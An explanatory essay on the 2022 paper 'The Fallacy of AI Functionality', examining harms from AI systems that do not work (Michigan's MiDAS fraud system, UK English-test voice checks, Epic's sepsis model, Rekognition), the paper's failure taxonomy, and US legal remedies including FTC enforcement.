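# The Fallacy of AI Functionality: harms from AI systems that do not work

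## The assumption that deployed AI works

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) is a research paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, I. Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst about the harm AI systems cause when they don't work. They argue that scholars, journalists and policymakers mostly discuss the dangers of AI as if the systems in use worked. Many don't, so the discussion misses a large class of injuries and the existing laws that cover them. "Functionality" means whether a system does what people sell or deploy it to do.

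The first case in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* comes from Michigan. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which searched unemployment claims for fraud and often ruled on them with no human check. In 2014, according to the University of Michigan's *Built by humans ruled by computers* (2019), it picked out the file of Brian Russell. Russell, a father of two young children, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

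The software was crude. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a 2023 federal appeals opinion on FindLaw, describes logic trees that produced a fraud finding if a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or ticked certain multiple-choice answers. If the claimant did not protest within 30 days, the finding became final and the state could collect from wages and tax refunds. Raji and colleagues put the false flags at over 20,000, which matches the state review behind The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016). Later counts are higher. A fuller review, reported by Charette in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, found that the algorithm had decided 40,195 cases alone and got 85 percent of them wrong, or about 34,000. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that about 40,000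 people were wrongly accused and that some lost their homes.

Compensation came slowly and reached few of them. Grant Bauserman, whom the agency had billed for $19,910 before declaring its own finding void, sued with others in 2015. In 2019 the state's supreme court let the case go ahead, but only for people from whom the state had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015. In July 2022, a month after the paper came out, the same court held by four votes to three that claimants could seek damages for violations of due process (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2022). The state then settled for $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022), and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,200 people share the money (Bridge Michigan, 2024), which comes to roughly $6,250 each before lawyers' fees.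 The state had separately refunded money it seized. The federal suit was less successful. The trial judge refused to let it proceed as a class action, and the appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity. The central issue in both suits was notice and hearings, not how often the software was wrong.

### The paper and its argument

Raji was at the University of California, Berkeley, Kumar at Brown University and Horowitz at the American Civil Liberties Union; Selbst teaches law at UCLA. They presented the paper in Seoul in June 2022 at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later. Large language models already existed, but the AI used to make decisions about people was mostly software built for a single task, such as scoring tenants or matching faces.

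In *Fake AI*, a collection of essays to which Raji contributed, Kaltheuner (2021) wrote that the field was on the "downward slope of the AI hype cycle" and was not heading towards artificial general intelligence. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, interviewed in the book, called much of what companies sell as AI "snake oil". He thought that remarkable progress on some tasks was part of the problem, because vendors could also use the label "AI" for products unrelated to that progress.

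The argument of the paper runs in four steps:

1. People who debate AI policy commonly assume that deployed systems work.
2. Many deployed systems do not work.
3. Their failures cause harms of their own, for which law and engineering practice already offer remedies.
4. So critics and regulators should ask first whether a system works.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* uses "fallacy" to mean the premise in step 1, not an error of formal logic. It calls this premise the functionality assumption and holds that most people in the debate never examine it. Step 4 also needs a reason to put this question ahead of the others, which the first three steps don't supply. The paper offers a practical one. It argues that although people can dispute what accuracy means in a given case, claims about performance are often easier to measure than other claims about harm, and harder for a vendor to dismiss.

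### Where the assumption turns up

To show that people assume deployed AI works, "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" looks mainly at people who were already worried about AI. It starts with ethics guidelines, drawing on a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues. (The review covered 84 documents, though the paper speaks of "hundreds".) Few of the guidelines acknowledge that AI might not perform as advertised, and those that discuss trust mostly aim to increase the public's trust in AI. Raji and colleagues similarly fault NIST, the US standards institute, for seeking to define trustworthiness largely by how willing people are to use a system, which puts the burden on users to trust rather than on institutions to earn that trust.

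People who call for "democratizing" AI (spreading the tools and skills more widely) assume that the tools are worth having. During the COVID-19 pandemic, there was a global push to relax oversight of data sharing so that more people could build AI for the emergency. Critics raised concerns about privacy, cybersecurity and discrimination, but for some time nobody tested whether the resulting systems were useful.

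Fairness research is the clearest example, because its methods often build in the assumption. A common approach takes a model, adds a constraint (such as similar selection rates across groups) and measures how much accuracy falls. This only makes sense if the unconstrained model was accurate about the right thing. Raji and colleagues cite an early technique by Feldman and colleagues that removes a model's disproportionate effect on a protected group while preserving the order in which it ranks people, even if that order is noise. They also criticize earlier work by one of their own co-authors, Selbst, who argued with Solon Barocas in 2016 that US anti-discrimination law would struggle with algorithmic bias, partly because one can often assume that a decision based on data mining is at least statistically valid.

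Companies have the same habit in hiring. Audits of hiring software concentrate on the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest rate for any group. They rarely mention whether the tool's scores predict job performance. A tool that selected applicants at random would satisfy the rule, apart from chance variation, but would be useless for finding good employees.

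Whether an explanation of an AI decision assumes that the model works depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan, in order to contest the refusal, can challenge the model's quality. But if the explanation is meant to tell the applicant what to change before reapplying, the advice is only as good as the model. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" also criticizes fears of misuse and of AI that escapes human control for assuming that the AI works.

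*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* calls the general pattern criti-hype, a word that the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021, according to Horning's *The postman always rings twice*. It means criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and repeats them as a warning. Vinsel's example, as Raji and colleagues retell it, is disinformation research that accepts the platforms' sales pitch that recommendation algorithms can steer what people buy and how they vote. The notorious product of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was barely better than chance at assigning personality scores. The paper also takes from Vinsel the phrase "wishful worries", for fears that can only come true once the technology works, or works too well. In 2024, Vinsel made the related complaint that academics who publicly decry technology's harms then study hyped inventions that hardly anyone uses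 yet, according to a summary in Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" acknowledges exceptions to the assumption. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on software as a medical device puts heavy weight on performance, and the EU's draft AI Act included checks on safety and performance before a product reaches the market. The paper's other evidence is a set of selected examples, with no count of documents that do and don't make the assumption. The review of guidelines comes closest to a count, but it only records what the guidelines omit. A committee writing ethical principles may leave out accuracy because it believes the systems work, or because it thinks accuracy is the engineers' responsibility. The evidence from fairness methods is better, since a method that preserves a ranking needs the ranking to be right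 whatever its inventors believed. The examples therefore establish that the assumption was present in several separate areas of AI policy and did some damage there, but they can't support a claim about most of the debate.

### What "working" means

The authors try three definitions of functionality and accept none of them.

The dictionary definition of functionality is fitness for a product's intended use. Raji and colleagues call this useful but incomplete, because some intended uses are impossible. The definition arguably still gives the right answer for software sold to read criminality from a face, since that software is unfit for its use. But "unfit" suggests a product that someone could repair, and no repair can make an impossible task possible.

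Living up to the vendor's claims is another possible test of whether a product works, but a weak one, because the vendor chooses the claims and a system can meet its specification without solving the buyer's problem. Charette notes that MiDAS came in on time and under budget, and that the agency proclaimed it a huge success. Judged by revenue, it would also have seemed to work very well, since fraud findings and fines raised the agency's takings from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year.

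The remaining option is to define functionality as meeting the expectations of stakeholders, meaning everyone with an interest in the system. This would include the people MiDAS accused, but it is too broad. People also expect privacy, courtesy and a say in decisions about them, and a definition that covers all of these no longer separates functionality from the rest of AI ethics, which was the purpose of the term.

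"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" classifies the ways in which systems fail instead of defining what it means for one to work. That is reasonable, and the lack of a definition hardly matters for a system as bad as MiDAS. It matters more when a system does only part of its job, or works for the agency but not for the claimant.

### Whether a broken product needs weighing

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* argues that we can weigh the costs and benefits of a product that works, but that the matter is simpler for a product that doesn't, which "does not deserve its spot on the market". This claim is stronger than the paper's argument requires.

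Suppose an agency handles 100,000 benefit claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and replaces its investigators with a screening tool. The numbers are invented:

| | Staff | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged as fraud | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Frauds caught | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Honest claimants accused | 3,800 | 2,600 |
| Frauds missed | 800 | 600 |

The tool is wrong in 65 percent of its accusations, and few people would say that it works. But the staff are wrong in 76 percent of theirs. Withdrawing the tool would mean that each year 1,200 more honest people are accused and 200 more frauds get through. Error counts don't settle whether to withdraw it either. If a claimant could clear up an investigator's mistake with a phone call but needed two years and a lawyer to undo one of the tool's, then the tool's 2,600 errors might well be worse than the staff's 3,800. Deciding requires weighing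 harms against benefits, which the claim was supposed to make unnecessary.

The argument still holds in the narrower case of a product that does no better than chance, or no better than leaving the job undone, because such a product has no benefits to weigh against its harms. The worst cases in "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" are of this kind.

Charette gives figures for another 22,589 cases in which a person had some part in the fraud finding. Of those findings, 44 percent were false, compared with 85 percent for the algorithm alone. The two groups of cases may have differed in kind, and 44 percent is itself a dreadful rate. Still, the number of people under suspicion grew fivefold compared with the old system, so MiDAS would have hurt far more people even if the error rate had stayed the same.

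An AI system can also harm people because it works. A government could use face recognition that never makes a mistake to identify everyone at a protest. The system would pass every test of functionality, and better engineering would only make it more dangerous. Raji and colleagues don't deny this. They call functionality a "necessary first step" towards protecting people and a minimum requirement for mass deployment, so other ethical requirements still apply.

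"First" is probably best read as advice about where to start when a vendor's claims are in doubt. Someone who thinks identifying protesters is wrong at any error rate has no reason to start with the error rate. They may also have a reason not to, because an objection based on mistakes no longer applies once the mistakes are fixed.

### Official documents since 2022

Official texts have since addressed functionality much more explicitly, though few of them are binding. The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, four months after the paper. The first of its five principles, "safe and effective systems", calls for testing before deployment, with the option of not deploying a system. The Blueprint never had legal force, and it disappeared from the White House website when the administration changed in January 2025.

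NIST has moved far from the position the paper criticised. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 lists "valid and reliable" first among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats it as the base for the others. The framework is voluntary. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, but not references to validity.

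The EU went furthest. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires an appropriate level of accuracy from high-risk systems, including software for hiring and for decisions on public benefits, and obliges providers to declare the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Those duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported, days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists accuracy among the subjects of the delayed rules. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and benefits, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the Act might not cover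 a European system like MiDAS, because the preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which fairly describes a logic tree.

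## Ten kinds of failure, and what the cases show

To find out how AI systems fail, Raji and colleagues started from the AIAAIC repository, a public spreadsheet of more than 800 incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, which journalists help to compile. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. In each, someone had claimed that the technology was AI, machine learning or data-driven, and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. The authors divided the cases among themselves, tagged each one with a cause of failure, and met between rounds to merge and regroup the tags. They ended up with ten kinds of failure in four groups:

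| Group | Kind | What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | The data have no plausible connection to the thing predicted | Inferring criminality from faces |
| | Practically impossible | Nobody has, or can get, the data the task needs | Predicting where crimes will occur |
| Engineering failures | Design | The specification is wrong for the task | Voice checks on UK English tests |
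| | Implementation | Developers carry out or test a reasonable plan badly | Idaho's Medicaid formula |
| | Missing safety features | Nothing contains a failure that engineers could foresee | A Nest smoke alarm that an accidental wave could switch off |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness | Real conditions differ from those in development | A Google search model that presented things *not* to do during a seizure as advice |
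| | Adversarial attack | Someone deliberately makes the system fail | 3D-printed masks that fool face recognition |
| | Unanticipated interactions | People use the system in ways its designers didn't plan for | Las Vegas police searching with unsuitable photographs |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | Someone makes provably untrue claims for the system | Microsoft's 2018 claim that its Chinese-to-English translation equalled human translators |
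| | Misrepresented capabilities | The vendor sells the system for a use it can't reliably serve | Amazon's sale of face recognition to police |

The table has no counts, so it doesn't show which kinds of failure are common. The authors also chose their examples after the tagging, from news coverage and academic papers, for how well the examples illustrated each kind.

### Tasks that no system can do

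In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that they said could predict from a photograph whether someone was likely to be a criminal, with 80 percent accuracy and "no racial bias". The Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of academics, argued in an open letter that the only plausible link between a person's looks and their propensity to commit crime is bias in the category of "criminality" itself. A dataset of criminals is a dataset of people whom police arrested or courts convicted. If the police stop people of a certain appearance more often, a model trained on that data learns to predict whom the police stop.

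High accuracy does not prove that a system works, because a model can score well by relying on irrelevant details. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported in 2016 that their software could tell convicts from other Chinese men in identity photographs about 90 percent of the time. Critics pointed out that the non-convicts in the published examples wore white collars and seemed to be smiling slightly.

Raji and colleagues class predicting criminality from faces as conceptually impossible, meaning there is no plausible connection between the data and the target. Taken literally, this goes a little too far. You can tell roughly how old someone is and their sex from their face, and young men commit more crime than old women, so a model could beat chance without learning anything about character. The better objection is that the task lacks construct validity, because what the system predicts doesn't stand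 for what it is meant to predict. Collecting more arrest records wouldn't fix this, since an arrest record doesn't stand for a criminal disposition.

"Practically impossible" is harder to defend as a fixed category. The Fallacy of AI Functionality gives the example of predictive policing, which would need accurate data on when and where crimes occur. It argues that such data "does not and will never exist", because victims leave many crimes unreported and police find more crime where they patrol. This argument is convincing for drug offenses but much less so for car theft, which most owners report because their insurers require it.

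Raji and colleagues accept that a task may be impossible for some developers and feasible for others. Their medical example is Watson, which IBM promoted as an aid to cancer care. US patient records are fragmented, full of errors and organized around billing. In one project, IBM used invented patients in place of real ones, and Watson produced "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. In another, at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, Watson could not reliably extract the timing of therapies from leukemia patients' notes. MD Anderson gave up after spending $62 million. Language models now read free text far better than Watson did, which removes part of this obstacle, but they cannot recover dates missing from the records.

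### The English-test accusations

The paper's example of bad design is the UK's use of voice checks to detect cheating in English tests for visas. In February 2014 the BBC showed stand-ins taking the speaking part of a test for visa applicants. The test's owner, the US non-profit Educational Testing Service (ETS), then used voice recognition software to search its recordings since 2011 for the same voice under several names. Two listeners checked each match. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), ETS ruled 33,663 of 58,458 UK tests invalid, or 58 percent, called another 39 percent questionable, and cleared 2,222. The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, revoked the visas of people with invalid tests where it could confirm their identities.

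Raji and colleagues write that experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 percent. If that share of "invalid" rulings were wrong, ETS would have wrongly accused between about 340 and 10,100 people.

But the range combines different error rates. An expert commissioned by the National Union of Students in 2015 put the software's error rate at 1 to 20 percent and the listeners' at up to 30 percent. Normally, someone was wrongly accused only if both made a mistake. The expert's upper figure for people wrongly accused was about 2,000, possibly calculated by taking 30 percent of 20 percent, or 6 percent, of 33,663. In 2016, the Home Office's expert put the rate well below 1 percent, which means fewer than about 350 people. So the experts disagreed about whether the number was in the hundreds or the low thousands, but neither suggested 10,000.

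Both estimates are weak. ETS had never used voice recognition on this test before, ran no pilot and had no control group. The Home Office's expert took a 2 percent error rate from a pilot on a different ETS test, then argued that the listeners must have reduced it, because they rejected 42 percent of the software's matches. That could mean that the listeners were strict, or that the software's error rate was much higher than 2 percent. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or could listen to many recordings.

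The National Audit Office looked at test scores instead. Of the people with invalid results, 92 percent had scored as fluent speakers, as one would expect if professional stand-ins had taken the tests. However, 100 people with invalid results had scored below the level required for study, which would be unlikely if they had hired stand-ins. The auditors concluded that cheating was widespread and that nobody could say accurately how many innocent people ETS had implicated.

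Appeals don't settle the number either. Raji and colleagues note that only 3,600 of the 12,500 people who appealed against immigration decisions won. But appellants won about 40 percent of the appeals that a court decided. Most had to argue on human rights grounds, such as the right to family life, so a win often had little to do with whether the person had cheated. The Home Office analyzed the first 385 appeals it lost and found that 17 percent of the appellants had proved their innocence and that in another 57 percent of cases the cheating was not proven. By March 2019 the state had forcibly removed about 2,500 people who had taken the test.

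This case fits the paper's category of missing safety features, which includes the lack of a working appeals process, better than it fits design failure. Raji and colleagues think the system put catching cheats ahead of protecting the innocent, but they concede that they can't tell whether anyone tuned the software that way. ETS also added human listeners as a precaution and told them to reject doubtful matches. The worse failures came later at the Home Office, which acted on the results for two years without expert advice and left many people with no direct way to contest the accusation.

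### Idaho's formula and Epic's sepsis alerts

In 2011 Idaho set out to use a formula to calculate how much Medicaid assistance each person with a developmental or intellectual disability could receive. Some people's allowances suddenly fell sharply. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, officials said the method was a trade secret, but a class action forced them to disclose it. The developers had built the formula to predict people's needs from past records, after throwing out two-thirds of those records because of data entry errors and nonsensical entries. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state's use of the formula violated due process.

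Raji and colleagues call this an implementation failure because the plan was reasonable but the data were not fit for it. They also list Idaho under missing safety features, because the officials who heard appeals felt they lacked the authority and expertise to question the formula's results. Watson also appears twice, as a practically impossible task and as a product whose makers misrepresented it. This overlap is useful if the purpose is to find everything that needs fixing, since Idaho could have cleaned its data and still had no one able to correct a wrong result. But a count of cases by kind would depend heavily on who categorized them.

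Another of the paper's implementation failures is a model from Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record software. It warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The test covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so it missed two-thirds of the cases and about seven out of eight alerts were false. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63 percent of the time. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, and guessing at random would give 50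 percent.

(Raji and colleagues add that the model "discriminated against under-represented demographics". This is probably a misreading. Wong's team reported poor "discrimination", which in medical statistics means a poor ability to tell patients with a condition from those without it.)

A later study from the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), suggests that even 63 percent overstated how well the model worked. Fahad Kamran and colleagues examined when the model gave its warnings in more than 77,000 hospital stays. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time. With only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the figure fell to 62 percent, and with only scores from before doctors had started to act on a suspicion of sepsis, it was close to chance. The model seems to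 have relied partly on signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests they ordered. This makes Epic's model a design failure as well as a failure of testing, since an early warning is only useful if it comes before doctors suspect sepsis themselves.

### Rekognition and the choice of threshold

Amazon's Rekognition compares faces and gives each pair a similarity score. The customer chooses a threshold above which the software reports a match. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California used Rekognition to compare every member of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, at the default threshold of 80 percent. It falsely matched 28 members. People of color made up about 39 percent of these false matches but only 20 percent of Congress.

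Amazon answered that police should set the threshold at 95 or 99 percent. It ran its own test at 99 percent, with a larger collection of faces, and reported no false matches. Raji and colleagues reply that Amazon's blog posts and sales campaigns had used 80 or 85 percent, that the advice to raise the threshold was in manuals that customers did not read, and that at least one police client said it was unaware of any need to change the default.

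The ACLU test compared 535 faces with 25,000 photographs, about 13 million comparisons in all, so 28 false matches is an error rate of roughly one in half a million. An engineer could reasonably call that excellent. But the searches falsely matched one in 19 members of Congress to an arrest photograph, and the error rate per search is what matters to a police officer. That rate also grows with the size of the database. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches but miss more true ones, and Amazon did not say how many in its reply.

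Raji and colleagues seem right to treat Rekognition as a failure of communication rather than engineering. The same software may be adequate at one setting and dangerous at another, and Amazon was best placed to tell the police which was which. A stricter default setting would probably have helped more than a better manual.

### How systems fail, and how often

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* opens with the claim that deployed AI systems "often do not work". The 283 cases can't establish this, because the collection includes only cases where something went wrong. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many such systems organizations deployed in those ten years, which nobody does. 283 failures would be more than 9 percent of 3,000 systems, but less than 0.1 percent of 300,000. The number of failures is uncertain too, and probably much too low, since a case enters the repository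 only if someone notices the failure and makes it public, and the claimants whom MiDAS accused spent years getting its failure noticed.

Some of the paper's other evidence does show how common problems were within a set of studies. The paper cites Nagendran and colleagues' review of studies that compared diagnostic image-reading AI with doctors. Of 81 non-randomized studies, more than 90 percent did not give full access to their data and code, and the median study compared the AI with only four experts. The paper also cites reviews of AI tools that researchers built for COVID-19. In the best known of these, Michael Roberts and colleagues (2021) found 62 papers on diagnosing the disease from chest scans that were good enough to examine in detail, and judged that none described a model fit for clinical use.

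These reviews are better evidence of how common failure was, but they cover research papers in one field, and hospitals never used most of the models. For deployed systems in general, it is fair to conclude that serious failures occurred in many sectors and that buyers often had no good evidence that a product worked. A regulator could act on that without knowing the failure rate. But the evidence doesn't show that deployed systems fail often. Finding out whether they do would take tests of a random sample of products in use, which the paper doesn't have.

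### General-purpose models

Most of the paper's cases involve software with one job. The taxonomy is harder to apply to a large language model because users choose the task after the model is finished. This makes it difficult to say that the specification is wrong for the task, and "unanticipated interactions" could cover almost any use. The same model may also be given an impossible task in one conversation and an easy one in the next.

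The two kinds of communication failure carry over best. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), a review by 75 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reprinted the taxonomy in its section on "product functionality issues"; Raji was one of the writers. The report's example was OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) showed that the claim depended on the comparison group. The top-10-percent figure seemed to come from a February sitting, when many test takers are retaking the exam after failing it. Martínez estimated that the same answers put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of first-time takers, and at about the 42nd on the essays. Later models are far stronger, so the example is now of interest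 for the method rather than the score.

Bengio's group renamed the topic "reliability challenges" in its *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists this and loss of control as the two risks under malfunctions. The report finds that current systems still sometimes fabricate information, write flawed code and give misleading advice. The group considers AI agents, which act with little supervision, a greater risk because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm. Existing techniques lower the failure rate, but not enough for many high-stakes uses. The new name suits general-purpose models, which can often do a task but not every time. It is also narrower, since it leaves out failures that occur because the task is impossible or the vendor lied about the product.

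A military incident from 2026 shows how awkward the classification has become. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the false report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Schuler (2026) summarizes CNN's story in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writing that an analyst at Special Operations Command had queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing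 to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN relied on four unnamed sources and could not determine what the ship was carrying.

The kind of failure depends on why the chatbot got the cargo wrong. If it erred because the manifest was unusual, this was a robustness failure. If the intelligence could not support the answer the analyst wanted, the task was impossible with the data at hand. The category "missing safety features" fits in either case, because anyone who gives analysts a chatbot can foresee that it will sometimes be wrong, and CNN reported that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

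The second use of AI has no obvious place in the taxonomy. It was a failure of communication, but both of the paper's communication categories concern false or misleading claims about what a product can do, and this failure could happen without one. The familiar format apparently made a chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence work, so the people who received it had less reason to check it.

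## Legal and organisational remedies

Raji and colleagues classified failures partly so that anyone proposing a remedy could say which ones it would prevent. They argue that much of the remedy already exists in law. An AI system that doesn't work is a defective product, and courts and regulators have long experience with those, whereas objections about discrimination or due process often raise hard questions about whether current law applies. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," they write. They discuss US law, but add that most jurisdictions have something similar.

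### What each claim requires

The broadest power belongs to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce, with a separate test for each. A practice is deceptive if it involves a misleading claim about a product and the claim is material, meaning it is likely to affect consumers' choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive or that any consumer was misled. The claim can be implicit, as when a product's design suggests an ability the product lacks.

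A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This test could cover a bad product even if the seller described it honestly. It could also cover failures that an attacker triggers, since the FTC has sued companies for leaving customers' data open to hackers. But the last part of the test requires weighing harm against benefits, which the paper suggests a broken product could make unnecessary.

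Products liability lets people sue the maker or seller of a defective product that injured them, whether or not they bought it. Raji and colleagues thought this could work for AI but saw three obstacles. Courts had not settled whether software is a "product". Most software failures cause purely economic losses, which courts tend to leave to contract law. The legal scholar Bryan Choi had also pointed out that nobody can guarantee that complex software is free of bugs, so it is hard for a court to say how much testing is enough. Raji and colleagues replied that they had more basic failures in mind, in systems that nobody should have shipped.

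"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" also suggests using the malfunction doctrine, which lets a court infer a defect from a product's failure to do what it was plainly meant to do. If your new toaster catches fire, you don't have to identify the faulty part. The doctrine would help people who have no way to inspect the model that harmed them. But it works best when one failure is strong evidence of a defect, which it usually isn't for systems that make predictions. Even a good sepsis model misses some patients, so a missed patient's family would still need error rates from thousands of other patients to show that the model was defective.

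Warranty law mainly protects buyers. A sale of goods carries an implied promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose (merchantability). If the seller knows that the buyer has a particular purpose in mind and is relying on the seller's judgment, the sale also carries an implied promise that the goods are fit for that purpose. US sellers can disclaim implied warranties in writing, software licenses routinely do so, and it is often unclear whether an online service counts as goods. Raji and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that AI that doesn't work "will breach both these warranties". A buyer who wins a warranty claim gets back roughly the price.

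Fraud requires a knowing or intentional misrepresentation and a victim who relied on it in good faith. It is hard to prove, but it can lead to punitive damages or criminal charges.

Finally, Raji and colleagues argue that discrimination and due process claims are easier to make when a tool doesn't predict what it should. Due process forbids arbitrary government decisions, and a decision based on a meaningless score is arbitrary. In employment, if a hiring practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer must show that it is related to the job, which is difficult if the tool's scores don't predict performance. The paper puts the question of validity before that of discrimination, but in an employment lawsuit the applicant must first show the disproportionate effect. This claim would therefore also fail against the random selection tool that satisfies the four-fifths rule.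 In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disproportionate effect, which leaves them mostly to private plaintiffs and the states.

### Buyers and everyone else

ScaleFactor, a startup in Austin, Texas, told small businesses that its AI could replace their accountants. According to former employees, dozens of human accountants did most of the work, either in Austin or at an outsourcing office in the Philippines. Some customers received books full of errors and had to hire accountants again. Compare their legal position with that of someone whom a state agency's software wrongly accuses of fraud, as MiDAS did in Michigan:

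| Claim | ScaleFactor's customers | Person the agency accused |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Strong: the company misdescribed its product | Weak: the vendor made its claims to the agency |
| Unfairness | Possible: customers couldn't see how the company did the work | Weak: the FTC regulates commerce, not state benefits |
| Products liability | Weak: they lost money | Weak: they mostly lost money too |
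| Implied warranty | Doubtful: bookkeeping is a service | None: they bought nothing |
| Fraud | Possible, if managers knew the claims were false | Weak: the agency relied on the claims, not the accused |
| Discrimination | None | Only if the errors fall more heavily on a protected group |
| Due process | None: the company is private | Strong |

Customers have several ways to sue or complain, but the accused person has only one good option, a claim about procedure, as in the Michigan suits. An agency could provide notice and a hearing and still use software that is usually wrong.

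The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which is not in the paper's list of remedies, can help people whom a private company's software misjudges. Raji and colleagues describe how the tenant-screening company RealPage attributed someone else's arrest record to Davone Jackson. Jackson lost a chance at low-income housing and lived in a motel room with a 9-year-old daughter for nearly a year. The Act requires companies that sell tenant-screening reports to follow reasonable procedures to make them as accurate as possible, and it lets the subject of a report sue. Companies therefore owe a duty of accuracy to the person a report describes as well as to the landlord who pays for it.

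The FTC has also used its unfairness power to protect people who didn't buy any AI. In December 2023 it announced a settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after alleging that the chain's system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. The shoppers received no money. The remedies in the paper protect buyers considerably better than they protect the people AI systems make decisions about, although the paper's most serious cases mostly concern those people.

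### The FTC's cases since 2024

Raji and colleagues were right that the FTC could act against false claims about AI without a new law. In September 2024, the agency announced actions against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, FTC staff noted that three of the five actions involved deceptive business opportunities, an old kind of scam.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Under the final order, from January 2025, the company had to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop making the comparison without evidence. A big practical advantage of deception law is that sellers are expected to have evidence for the performance they advertise, so the FTC didn't need to establish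 how often the chatbot's advice was wrong.

The cases continued under the Trump administration. In April 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. Independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or tuned the model only for academic writing. It later approved a final order requiring the company to have reliable evidence for its accuracy claims and to email eligible customers about the settlement. The order provides no remedy for writers whose work the tool wrongly labeled as AI-generated, though a false accusation could easily harm someone more than paying for a subscription to a faulty tool.

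Cox Media Group sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening", which it said used AI to target advertisements based on conversations picked up by people's phones and other devices. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and customers were buying marked-up email lists. Cox and two smaller firms agreed to pay $930,000 to compensate customers. The FTC added that if the service had worked as advertised, it would have broken the law by collecting people's voice data without proper consent.

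Victims may not get their money back even when a case succeeds. According to the FTC's August 2025 complaint, Air AI claimed that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service staff and that buyers of its services would make large sums. The FTC settled for a judgment of $18 million, but suspended all but $50,000 of it because the company and its operators couldn't pay.

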